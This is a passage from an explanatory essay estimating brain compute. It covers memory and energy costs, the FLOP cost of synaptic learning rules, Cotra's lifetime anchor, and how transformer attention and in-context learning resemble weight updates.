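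AI Impacts acknowledges another difference, which arises because brains have no hardware-software divide. A computer with a given TEPS score can follow the links of many different graphs, but nobody knows how to use a brain so flexibly. The brain's TEPS figure therefore describes the one network it already has rather than a general capacity.

Carlsmith also reports an attempt to convert TEPS to FLOP/s. AI Impacts found that eight leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each TEPS, which would give the brain $10^{16}$ to $3 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP/s. But this ratio depends on how engineers design computers, so the brain estimate changes when the hardware does. An H100 performs about $10^{15}$ FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so NVIDIA's record cluster had about 20,000 FLOP/s per TEPS. Counting only 64-bit operations, as supercomputer rankings do, reduces this to about 1,300. With the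 cluster's ratio, the brain estimate would be nearly 40 times as high using 16-bit operations and more than twice as high using 64-bit operations.

The cost of communication has probably fallen more slowly than AI Impacts expected. In 2015, it estimated that brain-level TEPS cost $4,700 to $170,000 per hour and expected TEPS per dollar to grow tenfold every four years. If an H100 costs $2 per hour, NVIDIA's result implies a cost of about $720 to $26,000 per hour. That is a six- or sevenfold improvement in a decade, while the forecast implied about a 300-fold improvement. This comparison is rough because the record-setting machine may not be the most cost-effective one.

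### Sharing one set of weights

Batching greatly reduces memory traffic for companies that run language models, because the GPU can read each weight once and use it for many users. For a network with $10^{11}$ one-byte weights on a Rubin GPU, reading the weights takes about 4.5 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one user's next token takes 0.05 milliseconds. With a single user, the arithmetic units would be idle about 99% of the time. With 90 users in a batch, the arithmetic also takes about 4.5 milliseconds, so all 90 get their next token in roughly the time that one would.

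Batching saves memory reads only if every user has the same weights. If 90 users each have a network that has learned different things, the GPUs must read 90 sets of weights to produce 90 tokens. Storing those sets takes 32 Rubins instead of part of one. A trained network can still be batched if its weights stay fixed, but one that changes with each user's experience loses the saving unless the changes stay small.

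Sharing one set of weights among copies of a simulated brain would save more storage than bandwidth. A standard dense language model uses every weight for every token, whereas a synapse does nothing until a spike arrives. At one spike per second, a synapse is active in only one of every 1,000 milliseconds. If 100 copies fired independently, they would rarely need the same weight in the same millisecond, so combining their reads would eliminate only about 5% of them. With 10,000 copies, it would eliminate 90%.

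The storage saving is available much sooner. About 350 Rubins can hold $10^{14}$ weights. At one spike per synapse per second, they have enough bandwidth to run about 77 copies from the same stored weights, even if the copies never share a read. That is between four and five GPUs per copy, ignoring the smaller amount of memory each copy needs for its neurons' voltages. If every copy learns separately and keeps its own weights, each needs its own 350 GPUs.

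A machine might avoid storing a full set of weights for each copy by recording only the differences from a shared starting point. Suppose learning changes 1% of $10^{14}$ synapses. Identifying each changed synapse takes about 6 bytes and storing its new weight takes 1 more, so the changes take up $7 \times 10^{12}$ bytes, or the memory of about 24 Rubins. If more than about one synapse in seven changes, storing a full copy takes less space. There is no obvious reason to expect small differences between brains, since two people's brains don't start from the same weights.

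### What has limited large simulations

Researchers who simulate large networks have run into memory limits for decades. *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models* describes a simulation with $10^{11}$ neurons and almost $10^{15}$ synapses that Eugene Izhikevich finished in October 2005. One second of simulated activity took 50 days on 27 processors. If each synapse received one spike during that second and each spike took one operation, the simulation would have needed about $10^{15}$ synaptic operations. At 3 gigahertz and one operation per cycle, 27 processors could have done these in about three and a half hours.

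The rest of the 50 days included updating the neurons and working around a shortage of memory. Carlsmith notes that storing the weights would have taken 10,000 terabytes, or about 10 bytes per synapse. Izhikevich didn't have that much memory, so he regenerated the brain's anatomy at every time step, which used more arithmetic but less memory. This works when a short procedure can produce the connections, but recreating what a particular brain has learned would still require storing the changes.

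Smaller simulations that include learning need less memory but still strain large machines. *Towards real-time, mouse-scale cortical simulations* (Modha, 2007) describes a simulator for networks half the size of a mouse's cortex, with 8 million neurons and 8,000 synapses per neuron, or $6.4 \times 10^{10}$ synapses in total. The simulator included axonal delays and spike-timing-dependent plasticity, and it ran on a supercomputer with 4,096 processors. Modha lists computation, communication and memory as constraints at this scale, so arithmetic was part of the difficulty. One Rubin can store more than 4 bytes for each of these synapses, but a human brain has 1,500 to 15,000 times as many synapses.

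Sending spikes can use up memory too. NEST, a widely used simulator that researchers at Jülich in Germany help develop, originally sent every spike to every processor. Each processor then had to check whether it held any synapses that the spike should reach. As Markus Diesmann of Jülich explains in R&D World, this check takes at least one bit per neuron on every processor. That is 125 megabytes per processor for a billion neurons, and it would be 12.5 gigabytes for a brain with $10^{11}$ neurons, not counting synaptic weights. Diesmann estimated that a human-scale network would need 100 times the memory per processor that supercomputers then had.

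The Jülich group and its colleagues removed this requirement in 2018. Before the simulation starts, the program now determines which processors need each neuron's spikes, and it sends the spikes only to those processors. In a test with about half a billion neurons, one simulated second took 5.2 minutes instead of 28.5. The model was the same, so most of the earlier running time had come from the way the program organised and moved data. Part of the memory problem in large simulations is therefore a software problem, though better routing doesn't reduce the number of weights to store.

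### The energy that brains spend on signals

Brains avoid moving weights, but they still move spikes, and this takes much of their energy. Estimates of the share depend on what counts as communication. Carlsmith cites 16% or 17% for action potentials in the cortex or grey matter, with another 15% for keeping neurons ready to fire and 44% for processes at synapses. AI Impacts counts mainly the energy used to send signals along axons and suggests communication takes at least 10% of the brain's energy.

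William Levy and Victoria Calvert arrived at a much higher figure in 2021. They estimated that the human cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication, 35 times as much. They counted the release of neurotransmitter as communication. Some other energy estimates group it with the work of synapses, which would lower the ratio. Still, their estimate makes it hard to claim that having memory and computation in the same place frees the brain from using energy to move data.

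The absence of a hardware-software divide does seem to make each movement of data in the brain more useful. According to figures that Carlsmith cites, a cortical spike uses about $6 \times 10^{10}$ $kT$, or $2.6 \times 10^{-10}$ joules, where $kT$ is the unit of thermal energy in Landauer's principle. A V100 running at 300 watts and reading $10^{12}$ bytes per second uses $3 \times 10^{-10}$ joules per byte, including the power for its arithmetic. A spike therefore uses about as much energy as reading one byte, but it can reach 1,000 or more synapses. A simulator that fetches a weight for each of those synapses would use at least 1,000 times as much energy.

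At full power, the 10 to 1,000 V100s needed for weight reads would draw 3 to 300 kilowatts, and the 3,000 to 30,000 needed for storage would draw roughly 1 to 9 megawatts. The brain uses 20 watts. Because memory and computation are co-located in brains, they don't spend energy fetching weights, but this can't explain all of the difference, since brains also use slow components and tolerate many errors.

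### How much of the traffic is necessary?

A machine that only has to match a brain's abilities may need much less memory. Storing 4 bits per weight instead of 8 would halve both the storage and the data read. Sparse activity can also reduce reads. If only a tenth of a network's weights matter for a given input, the machine can skip reading the other nine tenths, but it must still store them because they may matter for the next input. The brain figures already account for sparse activity, since they count a read only when a spike arrives.

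Larger reductions would need a different algorithm. Carlsmith thinks it plausible that the tasks don't require modelling every neuron and synapse, because neurons are noisy and many do similar things. If one stored weight could replace 1,000 synapses, the number of V100s needed for storage would fall from thousands to between 3 and 30. Nobody has shown that this much redundancy exists across the whole brain, and connections that seem redundant during one task may hold memories that another task needs.

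A trained network also doesn't have to resemble a brain. One with a trillion one-byte weights would fit in the memory of four Rubins, and it would need neither a list of synapses nor a separate read for each spike. Memory estimates for a brain would then be of little use in working out what hardware the network needs. They matter much more for a simulation that has to preserve the memories and skills stored in one person's synapses, because it can discard a weight only if the loss doesn't change them.

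## Should learning count as part of the brain's computation?

A brain changes its synaptic weights as it runs, so a machine that only stores and reads those weights leaves out part of what the brain does. Computing the changes takes extra arithmetic. Someone estimating the brain's FLOP/s can ignore this arithmetic, count it as part of running the brain, or treat it as the brain's equivalent of training. The resulting estimates can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

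### Three ways to keep the accounts

The simplest convention counts only signalling, with the slowly changing weights frozen. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Blake Richards, September 20, 2019* (2019), Richards, a neuroscientist at McGill University, finds it reasonable to separate the compute needed to reproduce a static snapshot of a brain from the extra compute needed to make the snapshot learn as a brain does. The snapshot is enough for many tasks, such as Carlsmith's example of tying your shoes, which takes little learning once you know how. Many other tasks end before the slower kinds of plasticity can affect them. Facilitation and other fast changes still count as signalling under this convention.

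A snapshot of a brain that could not learn would not be able to do a job the way a person does. It could answer a question about a document in front of it, but an hour later it would not remember the document. It would be more impaired than Henry Molaison, who could still learn new movements after his brain operation.

Carlsmith prefers to include learning in the compute needed to run the brain. Learning a new task is itself a task brains can do, so an estimate meant to cover every task has to include it. Brains also have no known switch that turns off all plasticity, so plasticity uses compute during ordinary activity too. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, suggests in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor Konrad Kording, September 11, 2019* (2019) that the brain might even use most of its compute to update itself, every second or every couple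 of milliseconds. He adds that artificial systems might need to do less of this updating.

The third convention treats learning as training and counts all the computation used for learning over the years it takes to produce a skilled adult. One can then spread this total over a lifetime. For a single brain that learns at a steady rate, the lifetime average is the same as that rate. Spreading the total makes a difference if most of the learning happens in childhood, or if many copies can share the result, which is possible only for digital networks.

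It is hard to say how much of a child's computation should count as training, because the same signals that let a child see a dog also drive learning at the synapses. Machine learning researchers avoid this problem by counting everything a network computes during training, including the forward passes that produce its answers. A comparable figure for a brain would have to include the signalling it learned from as well as the changes to its synapses.

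### What known learning rules cost

Nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Adam Marblestone left open whether it is backpropagation or something else. Known learning rules give examples of how much computation learning might require.

Hebbian rules change a synapse according to the activity of the two neurons it connects. The spike-timing rule is one of them. Some versions add a third factor, such as dopamine, and a simple rule of this kind is

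$$\Delta w = \eta\, m\, x\, y,$$

where $x$ and $y$ measure the activity of the sending and receiving neurons, $m$ is the third factor, and $\eta$ sets the speed of learning. Computing the change takes three multiplications, and adding it to the weight makes four operations. Carlsmith gives 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Many Hebbian rules also update a synapse when the receiving neuron fires. If that neuron fires as often as its inputs do, each synapse needs about two updates for every spike that crosses it, or 6 to 10 FLOP.

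Gradient methods, which include backpropagation, adjust each weight according to its effect on the error at the output. Carlsmith estimates that first-order methods, which use only the slope of the error, take about twice as much compute as a static network. He bases this on the experts he consulted, who thought that going backward through a network takes roughly as much compute as going forward.

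The usual count in machine learning is higher. In an analysis for Epoch AI, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla count the operations layer by layer. A layer with $a$ inputs and $b$ outputs has $ab$ weights, and its forward pass takes $2ab$ FLOP per example. The backward pass takes $2ab$ FLOP to compute how the error depends on each weight, and another $2ab$ to compute how it depends on each input, which the layer below uses in its own calculation. (The lowest layer can skip this second step.) The backward pass therefore takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, and a training step takes about three times as much as running the network. Epoch AI's measurements support the 2:1 ratio, after corrections for errors in the tool that counted the operations.

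Even a factor of three may be too low for a brain. Changing the weights takes 2 more FLOP per weight, which hardly matters if the network processes a thousand examples before each change. But an animal has to learn from experiences as they arrive. With one example per change, the total is $2ab + 4ab + 2ab = 8ab$, or four times that of the static network. Adam, a popular method for adjusting weights, uses about 18 FLOP per weight instead of 2, which would raise the factor to twelve.

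Carlsmith's factor of two is thus too low if the brain does something like ordinary backpropagation. This would matter little for his conclusion, because a factor of three or four still fits easily within the hundredfold range he allows for learning.

Second-order methods also use the curvature of the error, including how each weight's effect depends on the others. A full table for $10^{14}$ synapses would have $10^{28}$ entries, and none of the experts Carlsmith consulted argued that the brain does this. Perturbation methods, which try random changes and keep the helpful ones, need less arithmetic per step than backpropagation but many more steps. They could lower the brain's FLOP/s while raising the total FLOP needed to learn a skill. Richards doubts the brain relies on them, since people learn from comparatively little data.

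### Synapses with more than one memory

If a synapse has a single weight that changes easily, new experiences soon overwrite old memories, but if the weight changes only slightly, the synapse stores too little of each experience. In 2016 Marcus Benna and Stefano Fusi proposed a model in which each synapse has several internal variables that change at different speeds.

One can picture the variables as the water levels in a row of beakers, with a tube between each beaker and the next. The first level is the synapse's current strength, and learning adds or removes water there. The beakers get wider along the row and the tubes get narrower, so the later levels change slowly. If new experiences disturb the first beaker, water from the others gradually restores some of its old level. The level $u_k$ in a beaker of width $C_k$ follows

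$$C_k \frac{du_k}{dt} = g_{k-1}(u_{k-1} - u_k) + g_k(u_{k+1} - u_k),$$

where $g_k$ is the width of the tube between beakers $k$ and $k+1$.

Carlsmith very tentatively estimates that a model with these slow variables needs 2 to 30 times the compute of a model with one parameter per synapse. The range is wide partly because the compute depends on how often the program updates the slow variables. Updating all 30 at every step takes about 30 times the work. If each variable needs an update only half as often as the one before, the total is $1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} + \dots$, which never exceeds twice the work for the first variable alone. Christos Kaplanis and colleagues added 30 variables per synapse to an artificial network in 2018, and its running time grew by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. Carlsmith was unsure of the details, and running time can understate the extra operations if the processor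 previously spent time waiting.

The extra memory is harder to avoid, because a program has to store the slow variables even when it rarely updates them. At one byte per variable, 30 extra variables per synapse would multiply the storage by 31, so holding the synapses would take about 11,000 to 110,000 Rubin GPUs instead of 350 to 3,500.

### Why Carlsmith budgets 1 to 100 FLOP

Carlsmith's best guess is that the total including learning stays within the 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through synapse that he had already allowed for transmission. About 1 to 10 FLOP would cover Hebbian rules, short-term plasticity, or a doubling for gradient learning on top of a low-compute model of transmission. The upper end of the 1 to 100 range leaves room for a compute-heavy version of the Benna–Fusi model. He calls learning one of the largest uncertainties in the mechanistic method and supports his guess with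 evidence from timescales, energy and expert opinion.

Many of the changes involved in learning are rare compared with spikes. According to research that Carlsmith cites, 3% to 5% of dendritic spines in adult mice disappear over two weeks, and a similar share form. Even if a brain with $10^{14}$ synapses replaced 15% of them every day, it would make only about 170 million replacements per second. A simulation could use 10,000 FLOP on each replacement and add less than 2% to the $10^{14}$ FLOP/s needed for one operation per spike. Learning also involves slow processes, such as switching on genes, which takes minutes, and the chemical reactions that neuromodulators trigger, which can take seconds or longer.

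However, a rare change can depend on frequent calculations. A synapse that strengthens only when dopamine arrives must keep a record of its recent spikes in case dopamine comes. According to Open Philanthropy's notes, Marblestone thinks such "flag" variables are a more likely source of extra compute than slow changes to the weight. They need not take much compute. To update a fading trace when a spike arrives, a program finds the time since the last spike, divides by the time constant, computes an exponential, multiplies, and adds 1. This takes 14 FLOP if the exponential takes 10.

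The energy argument uses a 2003 estimate by Peter Lennie. Neurons in the neocortex use 28% of its energy to maintain their resting voltage, 13% to spike, and 13% to restore the ions that spikes displace. Maintaining the resting voltage of glial cells, which support neurons, uses another 10%. This leaves 36% for learning and everything else. If computation were proportional to energy use, learning would need at most two thirds as much computation as signalling. But Carlsmith acknowledges that the two may not be proportional. For example, a folding protein uses hardly any energy, yet simulating it atom by atom can require a supercomputer.

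Several experts gave figures in the same range. Richards thought it reasonable to allow about ten times as much compute for learning as for transmission, at roughly one FLOP per spike. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar budgets at least 10 FLOP per spike. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Prof. Barak Pearlmutter, September 23, 2019* (2019), Pearlmutter, a computer scientist at Maynooth University, guesses that learning doubles the compute required, and mentions a general method of computing gradients that multiplies it by at most six. He chose the factor of two because it comes from algorithms known to work on large systems.

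These opinions are weaker evidence than their number suggests, because most of the experts reasoned from Hebbian rules or backpropagation. Their agreement mainly confirms that known learning rules take little compute, and is weak evidence about a rule nobody has discovered. Carlsmith replies that ignorance alone does not favour a high figure, because being unable to rule something out does not make it the best guess.

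### Updates every millisecond, and ion channels

All these budgets count spikes. Much larger figures result if every synapse has to update itself continually, whether or not a spike arrives. With steps of one millisecond, $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses make

$$10^{14} \times 1000 = 10^{17} \quad\text{to}\quad 10^{15} \times 1000 = 10^{18}$$

updates per second. At one FLOP each, this is already $10^{17}$ to $10^{18}$ FLOP/s. A Hebbian rule at 3 to 5 FLOP would need between $3 \times 10^{17}$ and $5 \times 10^{18}$.

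A precise rule does not by itself require this much work. The spike-timing rule distinguishes intervals of a few milliseconds, but a program can store the time of each spike and calculate the interval later. Similar shortcuts exist for some three-factor rules. Suppose that a spike at time $t_0$ leaves a trace of size 1 that fades with time constant $\tau$, and that the synapse strengthens in proportion to the trace multiplied by the dopamine level $D$. By time $t_1$, the weight has grown by

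$$\int_{t_0}^{t_1} e^{-(t-t_0)/\tau}\, D(t)\, dt = e^{t_0/\tau}\big(S(t_1) - S(t_0)\big), \quad S(t) = \int_0^t e^{-s/\tau}\, D(s)\, ds.$$

If dopamine is the same throughout a region, the program can update one running total $S$ for the whole region every millisecond. It reads $S$ for a given synapse only when something happens at that synapse.

These shortcuts fail if the relevant signals differ from spine to spine and interact in complicated ways. Calcium in a spine depends on the local voltage, which depends on neighbouring synapses. A model that has to follow calcium closely may need an update at every step, in which case the higher figures are realistic. Richards mentions that the molecular machinery on the receiving side of a synapse could in principle add many orders of magnitude of compute. He also suggests an interpretation that needs less compute, in which most of this machinery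 simply keeps one weight stable. That would explain why interfering with the molecules disrupts plasticity, even if a simulation could replace them with a single number.

Kording argues for a higher figure because he expects the brain to optimise its ion channels along with its synapses. To change in a useful way, a synapse needs a signal about how it contributed to the neuron's firing. The same kind of signal could guide changes in ion channels, and Kording thinks the brain could provide it without using extra resources. Neuroscientists may have missed this because present techniques are very bad at measuring changes in ion channels. Since a brain has considerably more ion channels than synapses, a count based on synapses could leave out most of what the brain adjusts.

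The argument makes it plausible that learning changes ion channels, but a simulation may not need to adjust every channel individually. Kording himself suspects that modellers could divide a neuron into hundreds or perhaps thousands of compartments, each about ten micrometres long. Suppose a neuron has 1,000 compartments, each with 10 types of channel. If learning sets only how many channels of each type a compartment has, the neuron has 10,000 adjustable numbers for its channels. Across $10^{11}$ neurons this makes $10^{15}$, the upper end of Carlsmith's range for synapses.

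Kording's highest estimate, $10^{20}$ multiplications per second, assumes that each neuron works like a three-layer network that trains itself internally. This assumption multiplies his figure for simple neurons, $10^{15}$, by $10^5$. He also thinks that learning takes about as much compute as processing, so most of the difference between his high and low figures comes from how complicated a neuron is, rather than from how much compute learning takes relative to processing.

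### From a second to a childhood

Suppose $10^{14}$ spikes cross synapses each second and transmission takes one FLOP per spike. The brain's total FLOP per second then depends on how much one adds for learning. Multiplying that rate by $10^9$ seconds, or about 32 years, gives the total compute for growing up and becoming skilled.

| FLOP allowed for learning | Brain's FLOP/s | FLOP over $10^9$ seconds |
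|---|---|---|
| None | $10^{14}$ | $10^{23}$ |
| 1 per spike through synapse | $2 \times 10^{14}$ | $2 \times 10^{23}$ |
| 10 per spike through synapse | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
| 100 per spike through synapse | $10^{16}$ | $10^{25}$ |
| 1 per millisecond at each of $10^{14}$ synapses | $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ |

Ajeya Cotra used a total of this kind to forecast AI. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, considered several biological reference points for the compute needed to train transformative AI, meaning AI that would radically speed up economic growth. Her lifetime anchor assumes that training will take roughly as much computation as a child's brain performs while growing into a productive adult:

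$$10^{15} \text{ FLOP/s} \times 10^9 \text{ s} = 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

This is close to the table's total for 10 FLOP of learning per spike. Cotra did not expect $10^{24}$ FLOP to be enough, and multiplied the anchor by about 1,000, a figure she called somewhat arbitrary. Existing models learned much less efficiently than people. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of reading. Evolution may also give babies useful expectations, for example about faces or objects, that a network would have to learn.

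Another of her reasons supports counting training compute separately from running compute. She likened the brain's FLOP/s to the energy a biological structure uses, and the brain's lifetime FLOP to the energy needed to make that structure. In an earlier comparison by Paul Christiano, human technologies tended to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in manufacturing cost. If AI follows the same pattern, engineers could match the brain's running efficiency long before its learning efficiency.

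Cotra doubted the lifetime anchor even after the adjustment, because it implied a substantial chance that companies could already have trained transformative AI with less compute than the largest training run of 2019 (about $10^{23}$ FLOP), but no company had done so. According to CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, she gave the anchor a weight of only 5% in her forecast.

Training runs have since passed Cotra's unadjusted anchor for a human lifetime. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data Movement Limits to Frontier Model Training*, describe $10^{28}$ FLOP as a hundred times the largest run up to that point, so that run used about $10^{26}$ FLOP. This is 100 times the anchor and ten times the total with 100 FLOP of learning per spike, but it only equals the total if every synapse needs one operation per millisecond. Whether the largest run by 2024 had used more computation than a childhood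 therefore depends on how the brain learns, which nobody knows.

### Running costs against running costs

People often compare a brain's FLOP/s with the FLOP/s needed to run a trained model. If the brain's figure includes learning and the model's weights are frozen, the comparison counts work in the brain that the model isn't doing.

Suppose a language model has a trillion weights, uses all of them for every token, and produces 10 tokens per second. At 2 FLOP per weight for each token, it needs

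$$2 \times 10^{12} \times 10 = 2 \times 10^{13} \text{ FLOP/s}.$$

If learning is counted at 10 FLOP per spike, the brain's figure is $1.1 \times 10^{15}$, and the model seems to use 55 times less compute. Leaving learning out lowers the brain's figure to $10^{14}$ and shrinks the gap to a factor of five.

The result reverses when we compare training compute. Training the model on 10 trillion tokens, at 6 FLOP per weight per token, would take $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The brain used $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP over $10^9$ seconds, about 55 times less. The same model can therefore appear to use 55 times less compute than a brain or 55 times more.

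| What the comparison covers | Brain | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Using existing skills | $10^{14}$ FLOP/s | $2 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s |
| Working while learning from everything | $1.1 \times 10^{15}$ FLOP/s | $8 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP/s |
| Acquiring the skills | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP | $6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP |

The middle row assumes that the model changes its weights after every token, at 8 FLOP per weight. The rows show only which amounts of compute belong together, not that the model can do what a person can.

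Estimates that count only signalling may still include some compute that is needed only for learning. Marblestone suggests that the brain might have so many neurons because they make it more likely to find a good solution while it learns. Once it has learned a skill, a much smaller system might be able to do the same job. Engineers can distill a large trained network into a smaller one. A brain keeps learning in the same tissue that does its everyday work, so it may have to run the large network for life.

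## Do AI systems themselves separate running from learning?

A brain may need to keep its learning machinery running for life, but a company can finish training a language model and then run it without further training. Most companies still seem to work this way in 2026. But part of what a model does while running looks a lot like learning, and the usual compute figures include it under inference.

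### Frozen weights and their substitutes

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes the standard routine using an imaginary coding assistant called CodeBot. Its developers train it on code up to a cutoff date, freeze its weights, evaluate it and release it. People then use the same weights for months.

*Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) treats this static training as inherent to modern language models. *Catastrophic Forgetting Has an Architectural Solution* (2026), an essay promoting a new training method, states that every language model in production is frozen when its training ends. It is hard to verify from outside the companies that this is true of every model, and smaller systems, such as the spam filter described earlier, do learn in use.

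Companies have good reasons to freeze the weights. Training a network on new material tends to overwrite what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A safety evaluation also applies only to the weights the evaluators tested. Finally, a company that gave each user different weights would lose most of the savings from batching.

A frozen model can still use new information in its context, the text it processes before answering. Developers can also save notes from earlier sessions and insert the relevant ones later. For example, NeuronFeed's *Researchers propose CASCADE framework for continual AI learning during deployment* describes a system that stores past episodes and learns which ones to reuse, without changing the model's parameters. This is a bit like giving Henry Molaison a notebook, because the model has to reread the notes each time, however good they are.

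For larger changes, developers can retrain the model or add adapters, which are small sets of extra weights. *Learning, Fast and Slow* describes a training method that improves the text in the model's context as well as its weights. The method was up to three times as sample-efficient as reinforcement learning on the weights alone, and it kept the model's outputs closer to those of the original model. It improves training, but it doesn't by itself make the model learn from its users.

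### A matrix that changes with every token

Most language models are transformers, which use a procedure called attention to find relevant information in the context. For each token, the trained weights produce three lists of numbers: a key $k$, a value $v$ and a query $q$. The key works like a label on a file, the value like the contents, and the query like a search term. The model stores every key and value. To process token $t$, it multiplies its query by each stored key to get a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1. The output is the average of the stored values, weighted by these shares.

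Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*, show what happens without the softmax. The output is then

$$y_t = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^{\top} q_t) = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)\, q_t.$$

The sum in brackets doesn't depend on the query, so the model can keep it as a single matrix $W(t)$ and throw away the individual keys and values. Each new token updates the matrix:

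$$W(t) = W(t-1) + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad y_t = W(t)\,q_t.$$

In linear attention, a matrix multiplies an input to produce an output, like the weights in an ordinary layer, but it changes with every token. Its entries are therefore fast weights, while the trained weights that produce the keys, values and queries are slow weights. The update has the form of a Hebbian rule, because each entry changes by the product of one number from the key and one from the value.

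For example, suppose that $W$ starts at zero, the first token has key $(1, 0)$ and value $(2, 1)$, and the second has key $(0, 1)$ and value $(0, 3)$. Then

$$W(1) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W(2) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Multiplying $W(2)$ by the query $(1, 0)$ gives $(2, 1)$, the first value, and the query $(0, 1)$ gives $(0, 3)$, the second. Now add a third token with key $(0.6, 0.8)$ and value $(5, 0)$:

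$$W(3) = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 4 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The query $(1, 0)$ now gives $(5, 1)$ instead of $(2, 1)$. The new key overlaps with the old ones, so the memories interfere. A matrix can keep associations fully separate only if their keys are at right angles to one another, and at most $d$ keys with $d$ entries can be.

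Schlag and his co-authors reduced the problem with the delta rule, which first looks up what the matrix already returns for the new key and then writes only the difference:

$$W(t) = W(t-1) + \beta_t\,\big(v_t - W(t-1)k_t\big)\,k_t^{\top},$$

where $\beta_t$ is a learning rate that the model sets for each token. With $\beta = 1$, the third key in the example returns exactly $(5, 0)$, whereas the simple rule returns $(6.2, 3)$. The first memory still suffers, since two-entry keys leave no room for a third separate association.

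### The cost of fast weights

If keys and values have 128 entries each, the matrix has $128 \times 128 = 16{,}384$ fast weights. Each needs a multiplication and an addition when the model writes a token. Reading the matrix takes the same number of operations, so about half of this work changes weights. Engineers count all of it as inference, because the slow weights stay fixed.

In a transformer layer with a width of 4,096, writing to the fast weights would add only about 0.3% to the FLOP that the slow weights use. The layer has about $12 \times 4096^2$, or 200 million, slow weights. It would typically have 32 fast-weight matrices, with about 520,000 weights altogether.

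Ordinary attention stores each token by adding keys and values to a list, which takes almost no arithmetic, but reading the list takes much more. In a layer of the same width, comparing a query with $t$ stored keys and averaging the values takes about $4 \times 4096 \times t$ FLOP. At 100,000 tokens this is 1.6 billion FLOP, four times as many as the layer's slow weights use. The common estimate of 2 FLOP per weight per token leaves this out, so it can be far too low for a model with a long context.

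*Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (Irie and Gershman, 2025), a review for neuroscientists, reports that ordinary transformers still outperform fast weight models by a large margin at retrieving precise details. But fast weight models need a constant amount of computation per token, and those with the delta rule can solve some problems that transformers struggle with, such as tracking whether a sequence contains an odd number of ones. Some developers therefore combine the two.

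### From fast weights to synapses

The idea is older than the transformer. In 1987 Geoffrey Hinton and David Plaut gave each connection a slow weight and a fast weight, which were added together and learned by the same procedure at different rates. In the early 1990s Jürgen Schmidhuber designed systems in which one network learns how to change the fast weights of another. Schlag and his co-authors later showed that linear transformers, which other researchers had introduced to save computation, do essentially the same thing.

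Irie and Gershman explain that several newer models, including Mamba2 and Gated DeltaNet, also fit this description. The models differ mainly in how the matrix changes. Mamba2, for example, multiplies the old matrix by a number below 1 before each update, so old memories fade at a rate that depends on the input.

The review also proposes how synapses might do something similar. The fast weights would correspond to AMPA receptors, which carry most of the ordinary signal, and the value $v$ to the calcium that enters through NMDA receptors. Experiments suggest that AMPA receptors can change within seconds, which might be fast enough for working memory. Irie and Gershman call the proposal speculative and note that current fast weight models lack the randomness and timing windows of real synapses.

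The behavioural-timescale plasticity of place cells is a closer match. The keys and queries would come from one part of the hippocampus, and the value from the entorhinal cortex, whose input helps trigger the synaptic change. The same equation can therefore describe both a language model's short-term memory and a lasting change in a mouse's synapses, so the form of an update does not determine whether it counts as running or learning.

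### Does a prompt act like a weight update?

Even without fast weights, a language model can learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which is called in-context learning. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) suggests that the language model may be training a small model inside its forward pass.

Suppose that the prompt contains $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and the task is to predict $y$ from a new $x$ using a linear model $y = wx$. Starting from $w = 0$, one step of gradient descent on the squared error, with learning rate $\eta$, gives

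$$w = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad\text{so the prediction is}\qquad wx = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,(x_i x).$$

This is linear attention with $x_i$ as the keys, $y_i$ as the values and $x$ as the query. If the pairs are $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$ and $\eta$ is 0.4, then $w$ is 2 and the prediction for $x = 3$ is 6. An attention layer can compute this prediction without storing $w$.

The group then trained linear attention layers on many regression problems, typically with ten inputs and ten examples each. A single trained layer performed as well as one step of gradient descent and made nearly the same predictions. But these layers had no softmax and were trained only on regression problems. The group expected the result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

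Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, make a more general claim, which also covers attention with softmax. In a transformer, the output of attention goes into an ordinary network, whose first layer multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$. Let $a$ be the output of attention without the prompt and $a'$ the output with it. The same result follows without the prompt if the model adds to $W$ the patch

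$$\Delta W = \frac{W(a' - a)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a \rVert^2},$$

because $(W + \Delta W)\,a = Wa'$. For instance, if $W$ leaves its input unchanged, $a = (1, 0)$ and $a' = (1, 2)$, the patch is $\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$.

In a ten-layer transformer trained on regression, the outputs with the prompt matched those with the patches to about one part in a million. *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends the proof to a block like those in Google's Gemma models, as long as certain intermediate values are all nonzero.

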